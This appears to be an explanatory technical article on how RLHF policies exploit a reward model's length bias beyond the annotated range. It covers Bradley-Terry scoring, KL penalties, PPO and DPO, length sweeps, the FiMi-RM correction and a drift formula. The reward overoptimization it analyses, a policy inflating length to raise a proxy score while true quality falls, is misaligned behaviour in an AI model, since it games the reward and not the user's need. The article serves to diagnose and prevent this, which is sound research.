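# How policy optimization extends a reward model's bias beyond the range annotators judged

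## Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

Preference optimization trains a language model on people's choices between responses. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses of the chosen kind more probable. The comparisons cover only some of the responses a model could write, and the trained model may write others. Length is the best-measured example. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models on two public sets of comparisons. In Reddit TL;DR, which holds short summaries of forum posts, the preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 35.2. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the averages are 79.6 and 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, at lengths well outside the distribution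 in the comparisons.

Whether a bias of only three or four tokens can double the length of an answer depends on how training turns comparisons into a score and how far the model can then change to raise that score.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual pipeline, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. This supervised model becomes the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here it is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Annotators compare pairs of responses, many of them sampled from the supervised model. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons to give any response a single number. Finally, an optimization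 algorithm changes the policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, so that its responses score higher.

Researchers can deliberately limit the range of responses that annotators compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept only forum posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to reduce the effect of length on quality. They describe their comparisons as coming from a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries", but their policies still learned to write longer summaries.

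Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )
where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))
```

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

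```
loss = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )
```

Suppose two summaries have the same content, but one is 22 tokens longer. The reward model scores the longer one 1.22 and the shorter one 1.00. The difference is 0.22, and σ(0.22) is about 0.55, so the model predicts that 55% of annotators would choose the longer summary. If an annotator does choose it, the pair adds 0.59 to the loss; if not, it adds 0.81. If about 55% of annotators do prefer the longer summary in such pairs, a gap of 0.22 minimizes the loss and accurately represents their weak preference. The gap divided by 22 tokens is 0.01 per token. This is the slope b, the change in score per unit of the feature when other properties of the response are held fixed.

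The loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the objective below. Scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and no particular score means "long enough". The loss also reflects a difference between responses only if someone compared a pair that differs in that way.

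### The objective and its optimum

The score is a proxy reward. The true reward, the value people would assign on careful judgement, stays unobserved during training. Because developers know that the proxy is imperfect, they do not let the policy maximize it freely. They maximize

```
expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π || π_ref )
```

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and y a response drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat, and a smaller β lets the policy move further. (The letter has other uses in this literature: a coefficient of fitted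 curves in one of the papers below, label noise in another. From here on β is only the KL coefficient, and b only the slope.)

To get a sense of the unit, suppose the reference policy writes the long summary 10% of the time and the short one 90%. A policy that writes each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. A policy that always writes the long one has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the maximum in this example.

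The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

```
π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this distribution into the objective and rearranging gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is greatest when π equals π_opt.

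The formula tilts the reference policy towards high scores. In the invented example the long summary scores 0.22 more than the short one, so the optimum multiplies the odds of writing it by exp(0.22/β), starting from odds of one to nine:

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of long summaries | KL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 81 | 90% | 1.76 |
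| 0.025 | about 6,600 | 99.9% | 2.29 |

In every row, the annotators choose the longer summary 55% of the time, but the policy may write it a quarter of the time or almost always. The score difference divided by β determines how far the policy shifts toward the longer summary, and the objective does not require it to match the annotators' 55%.

The penalty is also meant to limit extrapolation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) says that one purpose of the term is to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid, and Stiennon and colleagues give nearly the same reason. But the KL divergence depends on probabilities, not length. Raising a response's probability from 10% to 50% adds 0.51 nats whether the response is 60 tokens long or 600. Moving the policy toward very long responses incurs a large penalty because the reference policy rarely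 writes them. Even then, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty, because a neural language model usually gives every sequence some probability, however small, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### What PPO and DPO do

Nobody can list all possible responses to compute Z(x), so training has to approach the optimum indirectly. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then changes the policy to make responses more probable if they did better than a separate network, the value function, predicted. The reward for each response is its score minus β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes the penalty as applied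 at each token and the score as given only when the response is complete. PPO also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, which is always measured from the reference policy. PPO is a form of online training because the policy itself writes the responses that the reward model scores. As the policy changes, those responses become less and less like the ones the reward model learned from.

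Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. They take the formula for the optimum and solve it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

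```
loss = − average over pairs of log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ]
                                    − β log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )
```

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. On the invented pair, with β at 0.1 and 55% of annotators choosing the longer summary, the loss is lowest when the odds of the long summary have risen ninefold, as in the table. DPO trains only on the fixed set of comparisons, and the policy's behavior away from them depends on how the network generalizes. The policy can still end up writing at lengths the comparisons did not cover, as did the models in the opening example, which Park and colleagues trained with DPO.

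### Two errors in the slope

Longer answers are not necessarily worse, and the added length may help at first. Problems begin with overoptimization, the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it similarly in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and describe a limit on the KL divergence as the consensus remedy. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed overoptimization with human judges, whose preferences became anti-correlated with the reward model's scores under heavy optimization.

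A bias towards length can contribute through a wrong slope inside the annotated range, meaning the lengths that occur often enough in the comparisons to constrain the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues measured something close to this by having labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then looking at the edits that also shortened them. Other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model may have learned to use length as a proxy for something that tends to accompany it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests informativeness as an example, since longer answers are often more informative, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

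Errors of this kind stay fairly small as long as the policy stays within the range annotators judged. If each extra token should add 0.004 to the score but the reward model adds 0.01, a response 22 tokens longer than another gains 0.13 too much. Gao and colleagues also analyze the case where the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each unit of proxy reward gained then raises the true reward, on average, by a fixed fraction of a unit, equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls.

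The most important error here is extrapolation, in which the reward model applies the same slope to lengths that have no labels. It can occur even when the slope is exactly right within the labeled range. Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and this stops being true somewhere beyond the data. At 0.01 per token, a summary 300 tokens longer than its rival scores 3.0 more, which Bradley-Terry converts to a predicted preference of 95%, although no annotator has made that comparison. If readers find the extra 300 tokens worthless, the whole 3.0 is error, and another 300 worthless tokens would double it.

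The training loss does not force the slope to continue beyond the data, where a neural network could also flatten out or turn down. Zhao describes the reward model's behaviour there as "learned rather than observed", and it has to be tested case by case. Gao and colleagues do report, from other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimized policies that produced very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. They also expect out-of-range failure to be the main reason why true reward eventually falls in their own experiments. They infer this from the shape of their curves, since the simple kind of noise described above cannot produce a fall, but they did not isolate length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same distinction in general terms, between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extrapolation failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change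 sharply with little warning.

Held-out comparisons from the same collection can expose a wrong slope inside the range annotators judged, and more labels of the same sort will help correct it. Neither does much about extrapolation, because both cover the same range as the training pairs. A reward model can therefore pass every such test and still misjudge the responses that the policy later produces. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a similar problem in which offline evaluation and advance mitigation of length bias often failed to prevent it once reinforcement learning began, although the report does not separate extrapolation from bias inside the range. Park and colleagues do separate the two for DPO. They found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the dataset, but a strong one on the answers the policy generated.

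## Finding where the annotations end and how the reward model scores beyond them

A developer can learn much about how a reward model extrapolates before training any policy. The labelled comparisons show which lengths annotators judged and how strongly they favoured the longer response. The developer can then use the trained reward model to score responses longer than any of these and see whether the scores keep rising with length.

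### Measuring the annotated range

The first step is to count the tokens in every response, using the reward model's tokenizer and applying any cut-off used in training. In *Loose lips sink ships*, for example, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) truncated responses to 512 tokens during supervised fine-tuning. A reward model trained with the same limit would learn nothing about tokens beyond the 512th, even if the raw files held longer responses.

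Next, the developer sorts the chosen and rejected responses into length bins. *RRM* (2024) does this for a set of reward-model training data and finds that around 60% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, with a large imbalance in the two shortest bins. This histogram gives a first idea of where the data thin out, but it can mislead because it pools all the prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for a fact and get answers of 45 to 55 tokens, while the other half ask for an explanation and get answers of 145 to 155. The pooled histogram runs from 45 to 155 tokens, yet no annotator compared two answers that differed by more than 10 tokens. Because the loss depends only on differences within a prompt, these comparisons constrain how the reward changes with length near 50 tokens and near 150, but not the difference in reward between a 50-token and a 150-token answer to the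 same factual question.

The range of lengths and the range of differences within pairs need separate counts. A table with the length of the shorter response down the side and that of the longer one across the top holds both. This invented example has 20,000 comparisons:

| Shorter response | Longer: 50–99 tokens | Longer: 100–150 | Longer: 151–300 | Longer: 301–400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
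| 50–99 tokens | 7,900 | 8,000 | 45 | 2 |
| 100–150 | – | 4,000 | 50 | 3 |
| 151–300 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Here the annotated range ends at about 150 tokens, although the longest response is more than twice that length. Ninety-five comparisons include a response of 151 to 300 tokens. If annotators chose the longer response in 60% of them, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Only five comparisons include a response of more than 300 tokens. If annotators chose the longer response in three of those, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. No annotator compared two responses that were both longer than 150 tokens, so the data contain no direct evidence on whether 300 tokens are better than 200.

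The length differences within compared pairs can be smaller than the full range of lengths without doing harm, provided the comparisons form a chain across that range. Score differences add, so if annotators compare responses of 50 and 100 tokens, and of 100 and 150, on the same prompt, their judgments also determine the gap between 50 and 150. Where the chain breaks, adding any constant to all the scores on one side leaves the loss unchanged, so the gap depends only on how the network generalizes.

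The average lengths that dataset papers often report can't replace this table, because they can hide large differences within pairs. If all pairs differ by 50 tokens and annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, the chosen responses are on average only 10 tokens longer (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50). Individual pairs in TL;DR may likewise differ by far more than the average gap of under three tokens. The same kind of table works for any other countable feature, such as list items or exclamation marks.

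### What the slope predicts outside the range

Suppose that among equally good responses 50 tokens apart, annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model the score gap is the log of the odds, and dividing it by 50 gives the slope:

```
b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 50 = 0.405 / 50 ≈ 0.0081 per token
```

With n such pairs, the standard error of b is about 1 / (50 × √(n × 0.6 × 0.4)). This gives 0.0041 for 100 pairs, which is half the slope, and 0.0008 for 2,500 pairs.

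The harder requirement is that the two responses in each pair be equally good. A slope calculated from all pairs 50 tokens apart also includes any preference annotators had for the extra content in the longer response. One remedy is a logistic regression in which the log odds of choosing A over B equal b times the difference in length plus another coefficient times the difference in a separate quality rating. The estimate of b depends on how accurate that rating is. It also describes only the annotators, and the reward model may have learned a steeper slope.

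Inside the range, b = 0.0081 means that a 150-token response beats an equally good 50-token one 69% of the time, and annotators can confirm or refute that. Every further 50 tokens multiplies the odds by 1.5. A straight line from 150 tokens onwards gives these predictions:

| Length of the longer response | Score gap to a 150-token response | Predicted share choosing the longer one |
| --- | --- | --- |
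| 200 tokens | 0.41 | 60% |
| 300 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 600 | 3.65 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 6.89 | 99.9% |

No annotator in the example compared a 600-token response with a 150-token one. The 97% comes from applying a mild preference for 50 extra tokens nine times, which assumes that the ninth addition matters as much as the first.

### Why the score may keep rising

The score of a 600-token response depends on how the network extends the function it fitted, which a theorem describes for some simple networks. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Training places the joints between the pieces where they help fit the data, and the outermost pieces continue indefinitely.

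To state the theorem, let v be a direction from the origin of the input space and x₀ = t·v a point far out along it. For any further step h in the same direction, the network's output f satisfies

```
f(x₀ + h·v) − f(x₀) → s · h     as t → ∞
```

where s is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the local slope and s shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers networks with two layers, trained with squared loss in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitesimal steps. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted to their predictions explained more than 99% of the variance.

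The theorem determines the shape of the extension but not its slope s, which could be zero. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) provide evidence on the slope from small experiments in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They fitted ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, each with one input. The plain networks typically continued the trend they had at the edge of the data. A reward model that did the same with length would produce the predictions in the table above.

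Xu and colleagues also prove that the straight extension is correct when the target is linear and the training inputs cover every direction. Spurious correlations break the second requirement because some combinations of features are then missing from the data, as in their example of an image collection where camels appear only in deserts. Comparisons in which the longer response is nearly always more informative have the same problem. They lack the long, empty responses needed to separate the value of length from the value of content.

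Kim (2025) derives an exception to the linear result in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The idealized network extrapolates quadratically if the training data lie extremely far from the origin and the new input lies close to it. With length as an input, this would concern responses much shorter than the annotated ones.

Many transformers use a smooth unit called GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Its output grows linearly for large positive inputs and goes to zero for large negative ones. A GELU network can grow on both sides of its training data because units with positive input weights grow to the right and units with negative input weights grow to the left. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a 64-unit network on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and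 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far outside the training interval, the network's slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the parabola's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges. The network grew on both sides in 14 of 15 runs with different widths and random starts. In the remaining run, every input weight was positive and the left side flattened to a constant.

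In the same study, a network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off instead. Its output settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target was 9 at both edges of the data. An output that levels off can therefore still be far from the values seen in training.

### Why a reward model may behave differently

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about endless growth to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. Reward models built on transformers generally do use normalization, and they do not receive length as an input. A transformer reads a sequence of token vectors, and a longer response adds more vectors, so length does not grow along a straight line from the origin. The network has to estimate length internally from positions or content, and beyond the training lengths that estimate might keep growing, level off or become erratic. The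 theorem on ReLU networks is therefore only an analogy here, but it gives a reason to suspect a continued rise and to look for one.

For a common design the rise must also end somewhere. The last hidden vector passes through a normalization layer, and a linear head turns the result into a score. Root-mean-square normalization divides the vector by the root mean square of its d entries, which gives it a Euclidean length of at most √d, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let u be the vector after the division, w the head's weights multiplied entry by entry by the gains, and c the head's constant. Then

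```
r = w · u + c     with ‖u‖ ≤ √d
|r − c| ≤ √d · ‖w‖
```

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Standard layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned shift, gives the same bound around a different constant. No response can score outside this interval, whatever its length.

A developer can calculate the limit on the score from the weights, but it may be too loose to matter. If d is 4,096 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, scores lie within 32 of c. If the score rises by 0.0081 per token, a response that scores c could grow by about 3,900 tokens before reaching the limit, and the policy may never be allowed to write that much.

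Normalization may flatten the score much earlier. In one-input experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, the outputs of networks with a single layer normalization levelled off quickly outside the data, wherever that layer was placed. They also prove that for infinitely wide networks of this kind, trained to convergence, the expected output stays below a finite limit however far the input is from the data. The limit grows with the number of training examples and can be loose. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds, because some weights that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalization.

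Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. The predictions tended towards a constant, usually close to the one that would minimize the training loss if the network ignored its input. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't favor any particular constant, because every constant score predicts 50% for every pair. A reward model that behaved the same way would give scores that stopped changing with length once responses were long enough, but the loss would not determine the level at which they settled. If that level were above the scores inside the annotated range, optimization would still push the policy towards long responses.

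Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are constructed to mislead the network. Policy optimization searches for responses with high scores, so it resembles an adversarial search more than it resembles blurring or rotating images. Even if most long responses received middling scores, optimization might still find some with high scores.

### Length sweeps and padding tests

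Theory does not settle this, so the developer has to measure it. The most direct test is a length sweep. The developer takes a few hundred prompts, writes a good answer to each, and rewrites every answer at several fixed lengths without adding or removing information. For the running example, lengths of 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 600 and 1,000 tokens would be enough. The longest version should match the maximum length the policy can generate. Park and colleagues, for instance, let their models generate up to 512 tokens when summarizing, more than thirteen times the average length of the preferred summaries.

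Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the sweep has to compare versions of the same answer. Subtracting the 150-token version's score from each of the others and averaging over prompts gives a curve that passes through zero at the edge of the annotated range. The curve's slope below 150 tokens estimates b for the reward model and can be compared with its slope above 150. Suppose the slope below is 0.0081 and the average score rises by 1.8 between 150 and 600 tokens. Continuing at the same slope would have raised it by 3.65, so the score rises about half as fast beyond the annotated range. The reward model still predicts that 86% of people would choose the 600-token version over the 150-token one, even though the longer version contains nothing new.

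The versions of one answer are not independent, and the uncertainty of the curve should reflect that. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) handles this problem in a benchmark's grading of medical answers, not in a reward model. It fits a least-squares slope of score against length over three prompts that ask for different degrees of verbosity. To get confidence intervals, it resamples whole cases 5,000 times, keeping each case's answers together. This resampling can be applied directly to a sweep, but using prompts to vary length works less well because a model asked for a longer answer will usually add content too.

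Expanding an answer from 150 to 1,000 tokens without adding content is difficult. The result may ramble, and the reward model may lower its score for rambling while still rewarding its length. Padding tests help separate these effects because they control what the extra tokens contain. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests a measure of information gain in dialogue by padding answers with text from responses to unrelated prompts, with repetition of points already in the answer, or with new relevant material from other responses to the same prompt. Irrelevant and repeated text changed the measure only slightly, while new relevant text raised it much more. A measure that mainly tracked length would have risen by similar amounts in all three cases.

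For a reward model, the most useful comparison is probably between repeated text and new relevant text. If repetition raises the score nearly as much as new material does, the model is rewarding length. If repetition lowers the score, the model may still reward length, but by less than it penalizes repetition. That result is reassuring only about repetitive answers. A policy can also lengthen its answers with introductions, caveats and examples, so the padding should include these too.

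On some prompts, the score will fall with length from the start. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model specially trained to give meaningful scores to unfinished responses scored answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" got the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the opening words lowered the score, which then jumped when the correct answer appeared. Adding that the city is also known as The Eternal City lowered the score, which then partly recovered. This is a single prompt and an unusual reward model, but it shows why the developer should also plot the curves by type of prompt. If the score falls with length on factual questions and rises on open ones, the average curve may look flat even though the policy is still rewarded for longer answers to the open ones.

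### Score-length curves from ordinary outputs

It takes less work to score responses that a model has already written and plot the scores against length. In an early measurement of this kind, Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 outputs of a supervised model with a reward model trained on the Helpful and Harmless data. Longer outputs tended to score higher, and Shen and colleagues call the correlation strong. Their appendix reports weaker correlations on evaluation sets from the same data, with 0.39 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, so length accounts for between 3% and 15% of the variance in scores.

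The plot has a logarithmic length axis, so a straight line means that each doubling of length adds the same amount to the score. The slope per token then falls in inverse proportion to length, and going from 300 to 600 tokens adds as much as going from 75 to 150. The measurement is therefore evidence that the score rises with length, but not that b is constant.

A correlation also does not show how the reward model would score the same content at another length, because the longer outputs in a sample may be better or answer different prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for reward models trained to have no length bias, along with signs that this training had overcorrected. Both can be true if the longer answers in the sample were more useful on average.

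Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve of reward against response length that could be nonlinear, as part of a correction method named FiMi-RM. They trained ordinary reward models from the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 comparisons from a version of the Helpful and Harmless data. They then trained a second network of about 6,400 parameters, which received only the length of each response, to output a number that correlated as closely as possible with the reward model's score. The function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length, apart from scale and offset, so the fitted curve estimates that average.

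The curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens. After that it is much flatter, and in some cases it turns slightly downwards. Near 300 tokens, where the plot ends, the score rises little or not at all.

This result is evidence against a constant slope, so a slope measured below 100 tokens may not hold for longer responses. It is weaker evidence about scores beyond the annotated range, because the fitted responses come from the training comparisons. The flattening therefore occurs inside that range or in its sparse upper end. The few long responses there have little weight in the correlation, so the end of the curve is poorly determined. Content also varies with length. If the longest responses tend to be rambling, the average score can flatten even though each extra token still raises the score at fixed content. Only a sweep of length at fixed content, extending well past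 300 tokens, would settle that.

### How FiMi-RM uses the curve

The correction trains the reward model further on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty, which is the absolute correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. Every eight steps training switches between the reward model and the small network, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes. The effect is visible in the accuracy on held-out comparisons, split by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter response:

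| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The chosen response is longer in 58% of these pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer response would score 58% overall, with 100% on pairs where annotators preferred the longer response and 0% where they preferred the shorter one. The uncorrected Gemma model scored below 50% when annotators preferred the shorter response, although its overall accuracy was an unremarkable 66%. Any developer can split existing labels this way to check quickly for a wrong slope inside the range annotators judged.

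Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to select responses and train policies. In best-of-eight sampling, which generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the Qwen model's average output fell from 148 tokens to 125. GPT-4 compared these outputs with the supervised model's, and the win rate, adjusted for GPT-4's own preference for length, rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. With DPO on pairs that the reward model had relabelled, the average length fell from 254 tokens to 174. With GRPO, an online method that resembles PPO but compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value function, outputs shortened from 1,285 characters to 999 and the adjusted win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4%. On a more varied collection of comparisons, best-of-eight outputs shortened only from 1,627 characters to 1,595, although the win rate still improved.

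The bend in the curve may not contribute much. When a straight line replaced the small network, the adjusted win rate in best-of-eight sampling was 71.7%, less than one point below the full method, and the outputs were slightly shorter. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so this simpler version amounts to penalizing the correlation between score and length directly. A polynomial curve did worse than no correction.

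The penalty also acts only on responses in the training batches. It removes the average relation between score and length within that data, but does not constrain the score of a 600-token response. The longest average output in these experiments was under 400 tokens, if characters are converted to tokens at the ratio in the best-of-eight results. The results therefore do not show how the corrected reward model would score a policy that had moved much further. Zhao and colleagues add that zero correlation between score and length may not be the right target, because people often prefer a fuller explanation.

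Answering that last question requires human judgement, and so does measuring the error at long lengths, because a sweep measures only how the reward model scores 600-token responses, not how good they are. A small number of new labels can be enough because the extrapolated predictions are so extreme. If the reward model predicts that 97% of people would choose the 600-token version and only about half of the annotators do, 40 comparisons are enough to reveal the difference, with a standard error of eight percentage points.

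## Calculating how far a KL-penalized policy moves along the biased feature

A length sweep measures how quickly the score rises beyond the annotated range. How much longer the policy's responses become also depends on β and on how much the reference policy's responses vary in length. Under some simplifying assumptions, a developer can calculate the increase before training.

### The drift formula

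Suppose the reward model adds b to the score for every token, however long the response, and nothing else affects the score. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of each length L by exp(bL/β) and rescales the result. Suppose also that the reference policy's lengths for a given prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The optimal policy's lengths then have a density proportional to

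```
exp( −(L − m)² / (2s²) ) · exp( bL/β )
   = constant · exp( −(L − m − s²b/β)² / (2s²) )
```

Completing the square gives the second line, and rescaling removes the constant. The result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean:

```
change in mean length = s²b / β
KL                    = s²b² / (2β²)
```

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for several features at once, measuring each in units of its standard deviation. The paper uses the result to construct examples of what can go wrong when developers remove a bias from a reward, and does not offer it as a model of real training runs.

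The mean length stops increasing when one more token would add as much to the KL penalty as to the reward. Shifting the mean by d tokens produces a KL divergence of d²/(2s²) nats, so the next token adds about d/s² nats and raises the penalty by βd/s². It also raises the reward by b. The two are equal when d = s²b/β. Halving β therefore doubles the change in length and quadruples the KL divergence. Doubling s, the spread of the reference lengths, quadruples the change in length, because long responses are then less unusual and a given shift adds less KL divergence.

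### A worked example

This calculation uses the slope from the earlier example, b = 0.0081 per token, and a reference policy whose response lengths have a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 25. About 2% of its responses exceed 150 tokens, where the annotated range ends. To isolate the effect of extrapolation, we assume that the true reward rises with length by 0.0081 per token up to 150 tokens, matching the reward model, and falls by 0.0081 per token beyond that. The reward model is then wrong only outside the range annotators judged.

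| β | Mean length | KL in nats | Responses over 150 tokens | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 125 | 0.5 | 16% | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | 151 | 2.1 | 51% | +0.41 | +0.25 |
| 0.05 | 201 | 8.2 | 98% | +0.82 | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 353 | 51 | nearly all | +2.05 | −1.24 |

The true reward depends on how far responses are from 150 tokens on average, so it peaks when the mean length reaches 150, at a β of about 0.1. It falls back to its starting value when the mean reaches 200, at a β of about 0.05. The proxy reward rises by 0.41 up to the peak and by another 0.41 between the peak and a mean of 200, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not see that the true reward had started to fall.

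The KL penalty does not prevent this. At the optimum, the proxy reward has risen by s²b²/β, and the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, is s²b²/(2β). The penalty therefore always cancels exactly half of the proxy gain. At β = 0.02, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 51 nats, yet it still scores higher than the reference policy on the training objective.

That last row also shows how much the calculation relies on the normal distribution. Under a normal distribution with these parameters, the probability of a response of 353 tokens or more is about 3 in 10²⁴. That is too small to check by sampling, and a distribution with a different tail would give a very different answer.

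### Choosing the inputs

The standard deviation has to be measured across repeated responses to the same prompt, because the policy changes its distribution separately for each prompt. In the earlier example, factual answers are near 50 tokens and explanations near 150, so the pooled standard deviation is about 50 tokens, and the formula would predict growth of about 200 tokens at β = 0.1. With the standard deviation within each prompt, which is only about 3 tokens, the formula predicts less than one token of growth. The slope also has to be estimated within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues show that a pooled regression of reward on a feature mixes the relation within prompts with the relation between them, and they expect the difference to matter for length because harder prompts get longer answers.

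Across a set of prompts, the average growth is b/β times the average of s². A minority of open-ended prompts can therefore contribute most of the growth. At β = 0.1, answers grow by 8 tokens on prompts where the standard deviation is 10 tokens, and by 130 tokens where it is 40.

The formula may need a different β from the one in the configuration file, because multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. PPO implementations often standardize rewards within each batch, which Lamparth and colleagues show is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a configured β of 0.1 is effectively 0.05, and the mean in the worked example is 201 tokens instead of 151. The standard deviation can also change during training, which changes the effective β. Subtracting the batch average has little effect,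 since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimum.

The formula describes the end point of training, which a run may not reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls it a simplifying assumption that training ends at the exponentially tilted policy, and Zhao says PPO only approximately optimizes the objective. A run that stops early will usually have moved less. The measured KL divergence limits how far the policy can have moved, whether or not training reached the end point. If the reference lengths are normally distributed, no policy at a given KL can have a mean length more than s·√(2·KL) above the reference mean, because the tilted distribution has the largest mean available at its KL. With s = 25 and a measured KL of 5 nats, the mean can have grown by at most 79 tokens.

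The derivation also treats length separately from content. Suppose the score is bL plus a term for everything else that affects it. If that term has the same distribution at every length, it cancels out of the distribution of lengths and the formula still holds. Usually its distribution varies with length, because the longer of two answers to a prompt often contains more. When length and score are jointly normal, the change in mean length is their covariance divided by β. This is the original formula with b replaced by the slope from regressing score on length among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

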